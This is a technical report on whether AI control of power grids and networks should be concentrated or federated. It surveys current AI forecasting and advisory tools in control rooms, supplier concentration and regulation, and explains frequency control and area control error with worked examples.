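# Concentrated and federated AI control of power grids and communication networks

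## How grids and networks are controlled, and where control can be concentrated

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to homes and factories, first over high-voltage transmission lines and then over local distribution wires. It stores very little energy, so the plants have to produce what customers are using, second by second. Grid control means keeping supply and demand matched without overloading any line or transformer. People in control centres do this with software, and much of the work is automatic. A communication network such as the Internet also needs control, to determine which route data takes and how much of a crowded link each user gets.

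AI systems could make many of these decisions, or shape them so directly that human approval changes little. An AI operator is an organisation whose AI systems have this role, whether it runs the grid itself or supplies the model to the organisation that does. Control could become concentrated, with a few AI operators covering a continent. Under federated control, regional operators keep authority over their own areas and coordinate by sharing agreed data and following common limits and rules.

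### One minute in a control centre

Every few seconds, instruments at substations and power plants report voltages, power flows and switch positions. Two mandatory reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require plant owners to supply the data that grid operators specify for real-time monitoring. On October 1, 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved new NERC definitions of plant owner and plant operator, which extend this duty to smaller solar, wind and battery plants of at least 20 megavolt-amperes that connect at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC estimates that the change affects 491 owners (Federal Register, 2025).

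Some readings arrive late or wrong. The meter at one end of a line may show 402 megawatts (MW) and the meter at the other end 371, though the line loses only a few on the way. So a program called a state estimator looks for the one condition of the grid that best fits all the readings together. In its usual form it picks the state *x* that minimises

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is the i-th reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter ought to show if the grid were in state *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A grid normally has more meters than unknowns. A bad reading therefore stands out as one that no plausible state explains, and the program can drop it.

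The state consists of a voltage at every point of the grid and a phase angle, which is how far the alternating wave at one point runs ahead of the wave at another. Angles matter because they fix the flows. Paganini (2023), in *Decentralization/centralization in controlling the Internet and the power grid*, gives the power on a line between points 1 and 2, in simplified form, as

P₁₂ = b · V₁ · V₂ · sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

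with V for voltage, θ for angle and b for a property of the line. Nothing in this formula lets an operator send power down a line of its choice, at least on ordinary alternating-current lines. The operator can change what the plants produce or open and close switches, and the flows then rearrange themselves over every available path.

That is why the next step, the N-1 check, takes so much computing. The N-1 rule requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component. In an invented example, a city needs 700 MW. A distant plant makes power at $30 per megawatt-hour and reaches the city over two identical lines, each able to carry 500 MW. A plant inside the city charges $60. The cheapest option is for the distant plant to supply everything, sending 350 MW over each line. But if one line failed, all 700 MW would shift to the other. Protective equipment would soon disconnect that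 line too, and the city would lose power. So the operator limits the distant plant to 500 MW and has the city plant make the other 200. This raises the hourly cost from $21,000 to $27,000, but the city keeps its power if one line fails. In practice, lines can often run above their normal limit for some minutes, which gives operators a little slack.

A real control centre repeats this test for a long list of possible failures. Another program then looks for the cheapest set of plant outputs that passes. Operators usually set these outputs every few minutes, which is called dispatch.

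Most plants then receive their new output targets as electronic signals, though control-room staff still give some orders by telephone. The Department of Energy notes that if supply runs short, the balancing authority may direct utilities to "shed load", or cut off groups of customers in turn. Automatic devices at the plants handle the first seconds after any disturbance because this control loop is too slow to respond in time. While instructions are going out, new readings arrive and the estimator runs again.

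### Who is responsible for what

All the alternating-current generators in a synchronous area turn in step, so the whole area has one frequency. North Americans call such an area an interconnection. The contiguous United States has three: the Eastern, which extends into Canada; the Western, which extends into Canada and Mexico; and one that covers most of Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the Texas interconnection and describes it as having only limited connections to the outside (ERCOT, 2025).

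Within a synchronous area, each balancing area has an operator, called a balancing authority in the US, that must match its supply, demand and scheduled exchanges with neighbours. By a count of its rows, NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025) lists 31 balancing areas in the Eastern Interconnection and 37 in the Western. Adding the single one in Texas makes 69, of which 61 are in the United States. The number changes slightly from month to month. WECC, which oversees reliability in the West, had 36 US balancing authorities on its register in May 2026, two more than in February, according to its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). Over the longer run the number has fallen considerably. EESI, an energy policy institute in Washington, once counted 135 balancing authorities, and the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, counted 74 in 2016.

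These areas vary greatly in size. In the NERC list, PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, has a peak demand of 147,178 MW. The smallest area with any demand peaks at 9 MW, and eight areas have no demand because they consist only of power plants. PJM and its neighbour MISO account for about 44 per cent of the Eastern areas' summed peaks, so by this measure the Eastern Interconnection is already fairly concentrated, even with 31 operators.

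A system operator is the organisation that runs a transmission grid in real time from a control centre. It is often the balancing authority as well, though many utilities balance their own areas. A reliability coordinator sits above both. It is needed for the N-1 check because a line that fails in one area can overload a line in the next, where the first area's staff have no instruments. NERC's definition, reproduced in OpenEI's *Reliability Coordinator*, gives it the "highest level of authority" over reliable operation and a view wide enough to calculate limits that no transmission operator could calculate alone. It can cut scheduled exchanges between areas or order changes to dispatch. WECC (2026) counts four reliability coordinators for the whole West.

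Grid control in the United States already combines federated and concentrated control. Dozens of organisations balance their own areas, and a handful can overrule them.

### How a communication network differs

A data network can delay traffic briefly. When packets arrive faster than a link can carry them, the router stores them until the senders detect the congestion and slow down. Paganini attributes the Internet's success with local control to this buffering, and to fibre cheap enough that companies could build far more capacity than they needed. Equipment from unknown parties can join and leave the network. A grid has almost no buffer, so every large machine that joins or leaves affects all the others. This contrast is weaker than it used to be, though. Operators plan traffic centrally in the core of the network, where buffers matter less, and Paganini finds centralisation growing inside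 Internet providers and cloud companies. The two infrastructures also depend on each other, because routers need electricity and power markets need telecommunications.

### Six layers at which control can gather

The physical interconnection is the first layer and the hardest to change. All operators in a synchronous area share the same frequency, regardless of laws or software contracts.

US law has divided authority over electricity since the Federal Power Act of 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025). A federal commission regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states and localities regulate most of the rest. Utilities may be private companies, local governments or customer-owned cooperatives. Legal boundaries need not follow electrical ones. For example, the Eastern Interconnection is electrically a single system but has 31 balancing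 authorities. Conversely, on April 1, 2026, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) became the first regional transmission organisation with services in two interconnections, across all or part of 17 states, according to Power Magazine's *Southwest Power Pool Announces Expansion of Service Territory*.

The other four layers are in the tools. The first is control software. Many operators may buy it from the same supplier, so a faulty update can reach them all. The second is the AI model that may underlie the software, which is a separate layer because competing suppliers can build on the same model. A plausible candidate is a grid foundation model, a large model trained on grid data such as voltages, flows and topology and then adapted to several grid tasks. The third is hosting. If three operators ran three unrelated models in the same cloud region, an outage there would still take down all three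 models.

The last layer is data. If two tools from different suppliers get their wind forecasts from the same weather service, a bad forecast will affect both. Data also accumulates at companies that receive measurements from many operators, which gives such a company a wider view than any of its customers has and more training data than its rivals.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail together from a shared cause. That cause can be in any of the six layers, but an organisation chart usually shows only the legal layer.

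### Operators and tools

Operator concentration means that few organisations have the authority to act on the infrastructure, while tool concentration means that many organisations depend on the same software, model, supplier or hosting. A grid or network can have either, both or neither.

| | One tool | Many tools |
|---|---|---|
| **One operator** | ERCOT, which balances most of Texas with one real-time dispatch program | A telephone carrier that buys its core routers from two manufacturers |
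| **Many operators** | The Western Energy Imbalance Market, where separate balancing authorities share one market program | The Internet, where separately owned networks run different equipment and agree on protocols |

The table simplifies these examples. ERCOT is a single operator for balancing, but Texan utilities still run their own lines. The Internet's networks share a weak point in the protocols they use to exchange routes. The Eastern Interconnection has 31 balancing authorities, but whether it belongs in the bottom right-hand corner also depends on how many suppliers they buy from.

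The Western market, run by the California system operator, is the most instructive of the four. According to Certrec, a compliance consultancy, it has grown since 2014 to include 22 balancing authorities in 11 states, with 80 per cent of the Western Interconnection's electricity demand. Two more were preparing to join in May 2026. SPP ran a similar real-time market for more than a dozen participants in eight states. Every member of the California market remains legally responsible for its own balance, but one optimisation program works out the real-time dispatch for most of the West.

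An AI model could replace the market program. Forty regional operators might each hold a licence, staff a control room and have the right to refuse any recommendation, but all send their grid data to the same model, on the same hosting, and receive dispatch advice from it. This system would be legally federated, but it would still be exposed to common-mode failure, because a fault in the model or its hosting could affect all forty operators at once.

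Suppose any such model gives dangerously bad advice on one day in a thousand. If the forty operators use forty different models that fail independently, at least one region gets bad advice on about 4 per cent of days, or every three to four weeks. Three or more regions get it on the same day about once in three centuries. If all forty use the same model, bad advice comes only about once in three years, but it reaches all forty regions on the same day. Sharing a model makes regional failures happen together but leaves their average number unchanged, at 0.04 per day.

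Both assumptions in this calculation can be questioned. A supplier with forty customers can afford more testing than a small utility can, so the shared model may fail less often than one day in a thousand. But forty models trained on similar data or built with the same software libraries will not fail independently. The calculation also leaves out the power lines between regions, which can carry a disturbance from one region to its neighbours whatever tools they use.

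The remedy for tool concentration is diverse tooling, in which operators deliberately use different software, models, suppliers and hosting so that one fault does not affect them all. Diverse tooling costs money and makes coordination harder, but a single operator can adopt it as well as many can. Breaking up a large operator does not reduce tool concentration if all its successors keep using the same model.

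How many organisations should hold authority over a grid or a network is a separate question from how many different tools they should depend on, and evidence on one may not settle the other. Neighbouring grid operators in a synchronous area have to share some control for physical reasons. Beyond that, operators can choose whether to share control at each layer, and the choice depends on what they gain by sharing it and how far a failure or an abuse of control would then spread.

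## What AI does in grid control rooms today, and who supplies it

In late 2026, AI mostly forecasts and advises in grid control rooms. It acts on its own in a few narrow places, such as a single gas turbine or part of a local distribution network. There is no documented case of an AI system running a transmission grid unsupervised, so AI has not yet concentrated authority over any grid. The supply of AI tools is more concentrated, since some of the projects described below get their model, software and hosting from one company.

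Deployments are easiest to compare by how much authority the AI has. At the lowest level, it only supplies a forecast. At the second, it recommends an action and a person decides. At the third, it acts by itself within limits people have set, such as switching only certain lines. At the highest, it would choose and carry out actions with nobody reviewing them.

These levels apply to systems that learn from data. Older automation has acted without human approval for decades. A protective relay disconnects a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second, and dispatch programs send power plants their output targets. But engineers can read a relay's rules and test them one by one, which they can't do with a large neural network.

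### Forecasts

A dispatch program needs forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Machine learning suits this job because utilities have years of records on how demand followed the weather. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that neural networks and other learned models now often outperform classical statistical methods. It cites one study in which learned forecasts, combined with live sensor data, cut grid imbalances by 30 per cent in the best case. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also presents better forecasts as a main benefit, along with real-time recommendations to operators.

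*AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites survey results from the International Energy Agency in which 70 per cent of the grid operators surveyed used AI to plan and manage equipment, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. That second share may be higher now, since the survey predates the 2026 projects described below.

An AI forecast can change how much power plants are scheduled to produce, even when the AI has no authority over them. The dispatch program uses the forecast like any other input, so an error can affect the schedule without an operator approving it. If a model predicts 3,000 MW of wind for the next hour and only 2,400 MW arrives, the program will have scheduled 600 MW too little from other plants, and reserves have to cover the gap.

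### Advice to operators

Much of the published work on AI advisers concerns eGridGPT, a research system from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It combines a large language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that follows live measurements. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, says eGridGPT is meant to help operators between receiving alarms and responding to them by changing plant outputs or giving switching instructions. During that time, operators look for a similar past case and study or simulate the problem.

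In one of Kroposki's examples, measurements stop arriving from several substations, and the system prompts the operator for a yes or no on restarting the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and prompts for a yes or no on rerunning the power-flow calculation. As frequency falls, it does the same for changing the plants' output. It also warns that an energy emergency may be coming and displays the relevant NERC procedure.

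This keeps a person in charge, at least formally. But Kroposki says the tool should handle volumes such as 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can think about alarms at that pace, so the tool has to condense them into a few questions, and the operator depends on it to pick the right ones. Kroposki's next step is a fully automated combination of eGridGPT and the digital twin, and his list of future control-room functions includes more automation, especially in emergencies.

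Other advisory tools are closer to daily use. According to Stewart and colleagues, California's system operator is piloting OATI Genie, an assistant for handling outage reports. Its staff must read many of these reports, often under time pressure, to work out how each outage affects the grid. The operator also runs the dispatch program for most of the West, so its mistakes about outages could affect areas that had no say in adopting the assistant.

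In China, the State Grid company's branch in Jiaxing, near Shanghai, has built a "virtual chief dispatcher" called Qihang for its distribution network. China Daily (2025) reports that a dispatcher used it to deal with a tripped line a few hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025. One of the company's dispatchers said a pilot cut the time spent looking up information by 30 per cent and made critical operations over 40 per cent more efficient. These are the company's own figures, given without explaining how it measured them.

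Dubai's utility, DEWA, announced what it called the world's first AI "virtual engineer". Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*, reported that it was due to go live in June 2026. The announcement doesn't show that it did, so this report counts the system as planned. Its listed functions are mostly failure alerts, diagnoses, simulations and recommendations for running plants more efficiently, so it would count as an advisory system.

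The US government is funding more ambitious advisory tools. On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy presented 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up research. One of them, led by Siemens Energy, covers topology control, or opening and closing switches so that power flows around a congested line. According to the trade magazine POWER, the AI will generate safe switching options and rank them by risk and by the operators' preferences, and a person will review any recommendation before acting on it. The first phase should produce an open-source prototype. Nearly all the awards fund first phases like this one, in which researchers try to show that an approach can work.

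At the same event, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory described the grid foundation models his teams have built. They estimate how a grid will behave without solving the physical equations again for each case, which is useful because there are so many cases to check. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures but almost 50 million possible pairs of failures, and uncertain weather and demand multiply these further. Hamann said studies for connecting data centres, which now take months or years, could run in minutes.

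These are a developer's claims about planning studies, where an engineer has time to check a surprising result. In a control room, the speed is useful only if the answer is right. Stewart and colleagues describe a compromise in which a neural network proposes an action and a conventional physics calculation checks it. This keeps most of the speed because testing one action takes far less computing than searching through thousands.

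Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services are trying out another kind of advisory system, which combines machine learning with explicit rules about physics because language models on their own sometimes produce false information. AZoM, a science news site, reports that they will test it in PNNL's own operations centre, on an Amazon cloud system, with scenarios such as hurricanes and cyberattacks. PNNL doesn't run a public grid from that centre, so a bad recommendation there wouldn't cause a blackout.

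### Automatic action within limits

The most concrete American case is Entergy Louisiana, whose AI uses smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are about to fail. Stewart and colleagues call this a successful example of closed-loop optimisation, meaning that the system's output triggers action without a person in between. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 minutes of outage by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. But they also credit it with sending out crews and getting weak transformers replaced early, which are ordinary maintenance decisions, so it is unclear how much of the switching the AI itself decides.

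In 2025, DEWA launched an AI controller for a gas turbine at its Jebel Ali complex, which it describes as autonomous. If that is accurate, the AI acts alone but can directly affect only one machine.

State Grid's subsidiary in Shanghai uses AI to coordinate virtual power plants, groups of batteries, chargers and other customer equipment that software controls together. CRI's *State Grid's 'AI + Guangming Foundation Model'* (2025), a report from Chinese state media, says these plants help regulate frequency and relieve overloaded lines by controlling customers' devices within seconds. People can't approve individual commands at that speed. If the report is right, the system acts automatically at the scale of a large city, but CRI was reporting on an industry award and gives no operating record.

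No documented case goes further than these. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, and CSIS finds that operators prefer software in an advisory role. One reason is that a wrong switching decision on a major transmission line can overload other lines across a region, whereas one on a neighbourhood line may cut off a few streets.

### PJM and State Grid

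PJM, the largest balancing area in North America, has worked since April 2025 with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet. Their first tool, HyperQ, reads applications from companies that want to connect new power plants. Some applications run to 6,000 pages, and Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* says that HyperQ checks them in minutes instead of the usual weeks. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) confirms that the tool is in use, but PJM is still evaluating how much it helps.

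None of this is real-time control. A mistake in HyperQ may delay a power plant, but engineers have months to notice. The arrangement matters more for the dependence it could create. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* describes Tapestry as powered by Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, so one corporate group supplies the application, the AI model and the hosting. Tapestry's tools are also supposed to give PJM an "AI-enabled unified model of the grid", according to pv magazine's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). Building it means combining PJM's grid data on the supplier's platform. PJM has announced no plan to use the unified model for dispatch, but if it did, it would depend on the same group for software, AI model, hosting and data.

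State Grid comes closest to using one model for one national operator. It released its Guangming model in December 2024, and CRI reports that headquarters and 27 provincial-level subsidiaries now have it. The company counts more than 600 uses, in categories that include grid operation, customer service and business management, but the count doesn't show how many affect dispatch or switching. The model's size is also uncertain. CRI calls it a trillion-parameter model, while a State Grid subsidiary's press release in The Manila Times (2025) puts it in the hundreds of billions.

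China Southern Power Grid, the country's other large grid company, develops its own AI tools. In December 2025, it and the Huairou National Laboratory in Beijing presented a separate power-sector model. Seetao, a trade site, reports that this model can infer the state of a grid in 35 milliseconds and that the partners have demonstrated it in Dali, Yunnan province. In July 2026, China Southern Power Grid (2026) also showed an AI agent that drafts a plan for a distribution network in ten minutes.

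State Grid's tools may be less varied than they appear. Jiaxing built Qihang locally, but it could still run on the Guangming model that headquarters distributes. China Daily doesn't report whether it does.

### Who supplies the software, models and hosting

A control centre runs on an energy management system, the software suite that contains the state estimator, the N-1 check and the operators' displays. The US has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The paper's industry advisers included staff of GE Digital, Aspen Technology and Siemens, which all sell energy management systems. There are no reliable figures for suppliers' market shares, so it is unclear whether the 140 centres depend mainly on three suppliers or on ten.

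These companies also have an advantage in AI. Stewart and colleagues find that utilities build AI themselves, buy a model, buy a product that already includes AI, or get it through devices such as smart meters. Large utilities can run test facilities and work with research institutes, but small ones usually buy a finished product and often lack the bargaining power to have it changed. Their choice of AI may be limited to what the supplier of their existing software has built in.

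Control can stay with a few suppliers even when AI runs on local devices. The meter company Itron has a platform that supports more than 13 million intelligent devices at the edge of the grid, and it is adding Nvidia hardware and software so that AI models can run on the meters. Each meter would then analyse its own data, but Itron and Nvidia would have supplied the AI for all of them.

Small utilities can also pool their resources. Dairyland Power Cooperative in Wisconsin built a private generative AI system called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. This gives them an alternative to the big technology companies, though every cooperative that joins will depend on Dairyland's system.

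Rules now limit concentration most at the hosting layer. Kroposki notes that NERC's mandatory security standards currently bar control rooms from using cloud services, so eGridGPT runs on the operator's own premises. Its developers want it to be small enough for a laptop. The rule does not reach every utility, and Stewart and colleagues observe that many smaller ones have moved to the cloud quickly because regulators watch them less closely. A cloud outage is therefore more likely to hit many small utilities at once than several large control centres. That could change, since Kroposki expects future control rooms to combine local computers with cloud services to save money.

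### Why a few suppliers may win

Suppliers with many customers have an advantage in training data, because the most useful examples are rare disturbances and any one grid sees few of them. If a certain kind of disturbance strikes each grid about once in ten years, a utility that trains a model on its own records gets about one example per decade, while a supplier with forty customers gets about forty. Foundation models strengthen this advantage because, as Choi and colleagues explain, customers can adapt them with little effort. Ready-made models appeal most to the many utilities that have avoided AI because they lack the experts, computers and labelled data.

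However, utilities have reason to hold back their data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, warns that a central store of operating data could help attackers plan a more precise attack. If large utilities refuse to let suppliers train on their data, the advantage shrinks.

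Testing and certification cost about the same however many customers a supplier has. In a hypothetical case where proving a model safe costs $4 million, a supplier with forty customers has to recover $100,000 from each, while one with four has to recover $1 million from each. The effect is partly hypothetical for now, because control-room AI has no settled certification. CISA points out that existing AI standards mostly address office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment. A strict certificate would make each model safer, but it could also drive out the smaller suppliers that keep the range of tools diverse.

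Changing suppliers is also difficult. A model has to be tuned to the grid it serves, and much of that tuning is lost when an operator switches to another. Data formats differ between products, and staff have to learn how the new system behaves and what errors it makes. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it, which would make even a temporary gap between suppliers risky. Buyers who foresee these difficulties may prefer a large company that will probably still exist in twenty years. Stewart and colleagues worry that some suppliers won't last and that somebody else will have to take over their products.

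However, large utilities can build their own tools, and the Siemens Energy prototype will be open source, so other companies could develop it further. Open code makes it cheaper to enter the market but doesn't provide training data, so I expect it to help established utilities and universities more than a new company without customers.

### What regulators require

Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector in September 2025, and they expected rules to keep falling behind adoption. The most detailed guidance is voluntary. Nine agencies, including CISA, published it on December 3, 2025. They come from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

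The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and it says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It places language models mainly in business networks and simpler predictive models closer to the machines. eGridGPT would bring a language model into the control room, though as an adviser. The guidance allows AI to support operators' decisions, but supporting a decision is harder to distinguish from making it when the operator only answers yes or no to a question the model has framed.

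CISA also tells operators to require suppliers, by contract, to disclose which AI features a product contains and where its models run. The contracts should also require suppliers to notify customers if they learn that their AI can give improper advice, and should let operators switch AI features off. These terms would help an operator discover that two of its products depend on the same model. Small utilities have little bargaining power and may struggle to get them.

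Some US states have started by asking utilities what AI they use. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, including the types they use. The first reports are due within 60 days, by mid-November. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* quotes officials who call the order one of the first such efforts in the country. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

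In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they want details of each AI system, its human oversight and the outside vendors involved. If many states asked for the vendor details in the same form, regulators could gauge tool concentration by counting how many utilities depend on each supplier. State regulators would still lack part of the information, because regional operators such as PJM, which run dispatch, are regulated mainly at the federal level.

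An inventory also doesn't record what a system did on a particular day. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Without such records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an error was caused by the AI or by the person who followed its advice.

The European Union has gone further and requires record-keeping by law. Its AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity or in critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers of such systems must provide for automatic logging and human oversight, among other duties. A model that protects equipment from overload would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that only forecasts demand or finds the cheapest dispatch would. The duties were to apply from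 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this category, the National Law Review reported.

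## Frequency and voltage: which control must be shared and which is local

One argument for putting a whole synchronous area under a single AI operator is that the whole area shares one frequency. When a power plant fails in Portugal, the frequency drops in Poland as well, so the grid seems to need a single controller.

Existing grids contradict this. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document for training operators, also compares each North American interconnection to a single large machine. Texas and Quebec have one balancing authority each and the Eastern and Western Interconnections have dozens, yet all four keep their frequency close to 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

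Physics forces operators to share some things, and what they must share depends on the time scale. The table lists the layers of control from fastest to slowest. Its time frames for inertia, droop and automatic generation control come from NERC.

| Layer | What it measures | What acts | How fast | Central party needed in real time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Current and voltage at one piece of equipment | The relay and its circuit breaker | About a tenth of a second | No |
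| Inertia | Nothing | The spinning mass of generators | At once, for up to about 12 seconds | No |
| Droop response | Frequency at the plant | The plant's own speed control | Starts within seconds, main effect at 10–60 seconds | No |
| Automatic generation control | Frequency and flows across the area's borders | Each balancing area's control computer | New readings every 2–6 seconds, correction over 1–10 minutes | No, but areas need common data |
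| Dispatch | The state of the grid, forecasts and costs | A dispatch program and control-room staff | Every few minutes | Someone needs a wide view of line limits |

### Why the first response has to be local

A protective relay has to open its circuit breaker before a short circuit damages equipment or pulls nearby generators out of step. Some relays compare readings from both ends of a line, but they operate without instructions from a control centre. Engineers coordinate the settings beforehand so the relay nearest the fault acts first.

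When a power plant fails, customers go on drawing the same power. The missing energy comes out of the remaining generators, which slow down. The inertia constant H gives the size of this store: a generator with H = 4 seconds holds enough energy of motion to supply its full rated power for four seconds. A system whose generators have a total rating S therefore stores H·S. Energy of motion grows with the square of speed, so a small frequency change Δf changes the store by 2·H·S·Δf/f₀, where f₀ is the normal frequency. The store has to shrink as fast as the missing power ΔP drains it, which gives the rate of change of frequency:

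df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, uses a loss of 3 gigawatts (GW) as the standard test for Continental Europe. On a 300 GW system with H = 4 seconds and a normal frequency of 50 Hz, that loss would make frequency fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 300) = 0.0625 Hz per second.

Frequency can fall only slightly before disconnections begin. Under ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022), hydro storage plants and customers with interruptible contracts start to disconnect below 49.8 Hz, and other customers below 49 Hz. If nothing slowed the fall, frequency would reach 49.8 Hz in 3.2 seconds and 49 Hz in 16.

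A control centre that collects readings every two to six seconds might not receive a new one before frequency fell below 49.8 Hz. Engineers could build a faster central controller, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about ten milliseconds, but it would still depend on distant meters, communication links and computers, some of which the fault may have disabled. A device at the plant only needs to measure the frequency there, which changes within seconds of a shortage anywhere in the interconnection.

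The case for local action is even stronger if the grid breaks apart. Suppose a region is importing 10 GW when the lines to its neighbours disconnect, and its generators have a total rating of 50 GW and H = 2 seconds. Frequency falls at 2.5 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 0.4 seconds. The continental controller may be on the other side of the break, so relays inside the region have to disconnect customers by themselves, at thresholds engineers set long beforehand.

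### Droop

Inertia slows the fall in frequency but can't stop it. The next layer is the governor, a speed control at each plant that admits more steam, water or gas as frequency drops. Its droop setting R determines how much more power the plant produces:

ΔP / P_rated = −(Δf / f₀) / R

NERC gives 5 per cent as a typical droop. If frequency on a 50 Hz grid falls by 0.1 Hz, or 0.2 per cent, a 500 MW plant with this setting adds 20 MW, or 4 per cent of its capacity. This calculation does not account for the fact that governors usually do not respond to very small deviations.

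Droop assigns each plant a definite output for each frequency. If every governor instead tried to restore exactly 50 Hz, small meter errors would set plants against each other, because no two meters read exactly the same. A plant reading 49.999 Hz would keep raising its output while a neighbour reading 50.001 Hz kept lowering its own. With droop, thousands of plants can share the work in proportion to their size without exchanging a message. The drawback is that frequency settles below its target, since the plants produce the extra power only while frequency is low.

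In NERC's example from Texas, 759 MW of generation failed and frequency settled 0.118 Hz low. Governors supplied 581 MW of the shortfall, and customers' demand fell by the other 178 MW, mainly because motors turn more slowly at a lower frequency. Even under ERCOT's very concentrated control, local equipment responds first.

Governors can't raise output if their plants are already running at full capacity. Someone has to keep spare capacity ready before anything fails, and the operators in a synchronous area depend on each other for this reserve. A version of the European rules that National Grid, the British grid company, published with commentary sets the total reserve for the synchronous area and assigns each operator a share. An operator that kept less than its share would be relying on the other operators' reserves.

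Sharing one frequency across a larger grid also limits how far it falls when generation is lost. By NERC's figures, losing 1,000 MW lowers frequency by about 0.148 Hz in Texas but only 0.048 Hz in the much larger Eastern Interconnection. Operators get this benefit from the physical connection between their grids, with or without a common control room.

### Area control error

Someone still has to replace the lost power and return frequency to its target. Paganini assigns this job to the system operator, through a slower control loop. In an area with many operators, each has to work out how much of the shortfall is its own. They can't tell from frequency, because it falls for all of them.

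The solution is to measure the flows across each area's borders as well. Let dᵢ be the unexpected change in area i's own balance, negative for a loss. The area's plants and customers respond to a frequency change Δf with −βᵢ·Δf, where βᵢ is the area's frequency response in MW per Hz. Whatever remains crosses the border, so exports differ from their schedule by

ΔPᵢ = dᵢ − βᵢ · Δf

One area's exports are another's imports, so these differences add up to zero over the whole synchronous area. Frequency therefore settles at Δf = Σdᵢ / Σβᵢ. Rearranging the formula for exports gives

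dᵢ = ΔPᵢ + βᵢ · Δf

An operator can measure ΔPᵢ and Δf without leaving its own area, and it can estimate βᵢ from past disturbances. European operators call this estimate the K-factor. Putting it into the formula gives the area control error, or ACE:

ACEᵢ = ΔPᵢ + Kᵢ · Δf

Take two areas with responses of 3,000 and 2,000 MW/Hz, and suppose the second loses 500 MW. Frequency falls by 500 / 5,000 = 0.1 Hz. Plants and customers in the first area respond with 300 MW, all of which flows to the second. The second area's own response covers the other 200 MW. The two errors are

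ACE₁ = 300 + 3,000 × (−0.1) = 0 MW

ACE₂ = −300 + 2,000 × (−0.1) = −500 MW

The first operator can tell that the extra exports are only its normal support for frequency, so it leaves them alone. The second can tell that it is short by exactly 500 MW. Neither has to consult the other or a common controller. The second area's automatic generation control, a program that adjusts selected power plants every few seconds, then raises output by 500 MW. As frequency recovers, the governors in the first area withdraw their support.

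In these formulas, exports are positive and K is a positive number, as is standard among European operators. NERC puts a minus sign before the frequency term and states its equivalent of K, the frequency bias, as a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz. Both conventions give the same errors.

The formula needs both terms. If the first operator looked only at its border flows, it would see 300 MW of unscheduled exports and cut its output, which would push frequency down further. If both operators looked only at frequency, both would raise output, and the first would pay to replace a plant it hadn't lost.

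The method also works with rough estimates of K. If the first operator assumed 2,500 MW/Hz, its error would be +50 MW and it would withdraw a little support too early. If it assumed 3,500, it would add 50 MW that it wasn't required to supply. NERC cites early research that found overestimates safer. In either case, adding all the areas' errors together cancels the border terms and leaves ΣKᵢ · Δf, so once every operator brings its own error to zero, frequency must be back at its target.

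This form of control predates modern computing. NERC's *White Paper on the Calculation of Reporting ACE* (2015) says it had been the preferred method in North America for 75 years. ENTSO-E (2012) describes the same division of work in Continental Europe, where separate controllers have error limits derived from one frequency target for the whole area.

NERC can even grade operators without directing them. It gives each balancing authority a score for every minute:

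score = 100 × [2 − c · (frequency error) · ACE]

The constant c adjusts for the size of the area. An operator scores below 200 if its error pushes frequency further from the target and above 200 if its error moves it closer. Its score over any twelve months must be at least 100.

### Where this method can fail

Each operator relies on its own readings. Suppose the second area's border meter in the example always reads 300 MW too high. Both controllers bring their calculated errors to zero, but frequency settles 0.06 Hz below target. Neither operator has any reason to act, because both control rooms display zero error.

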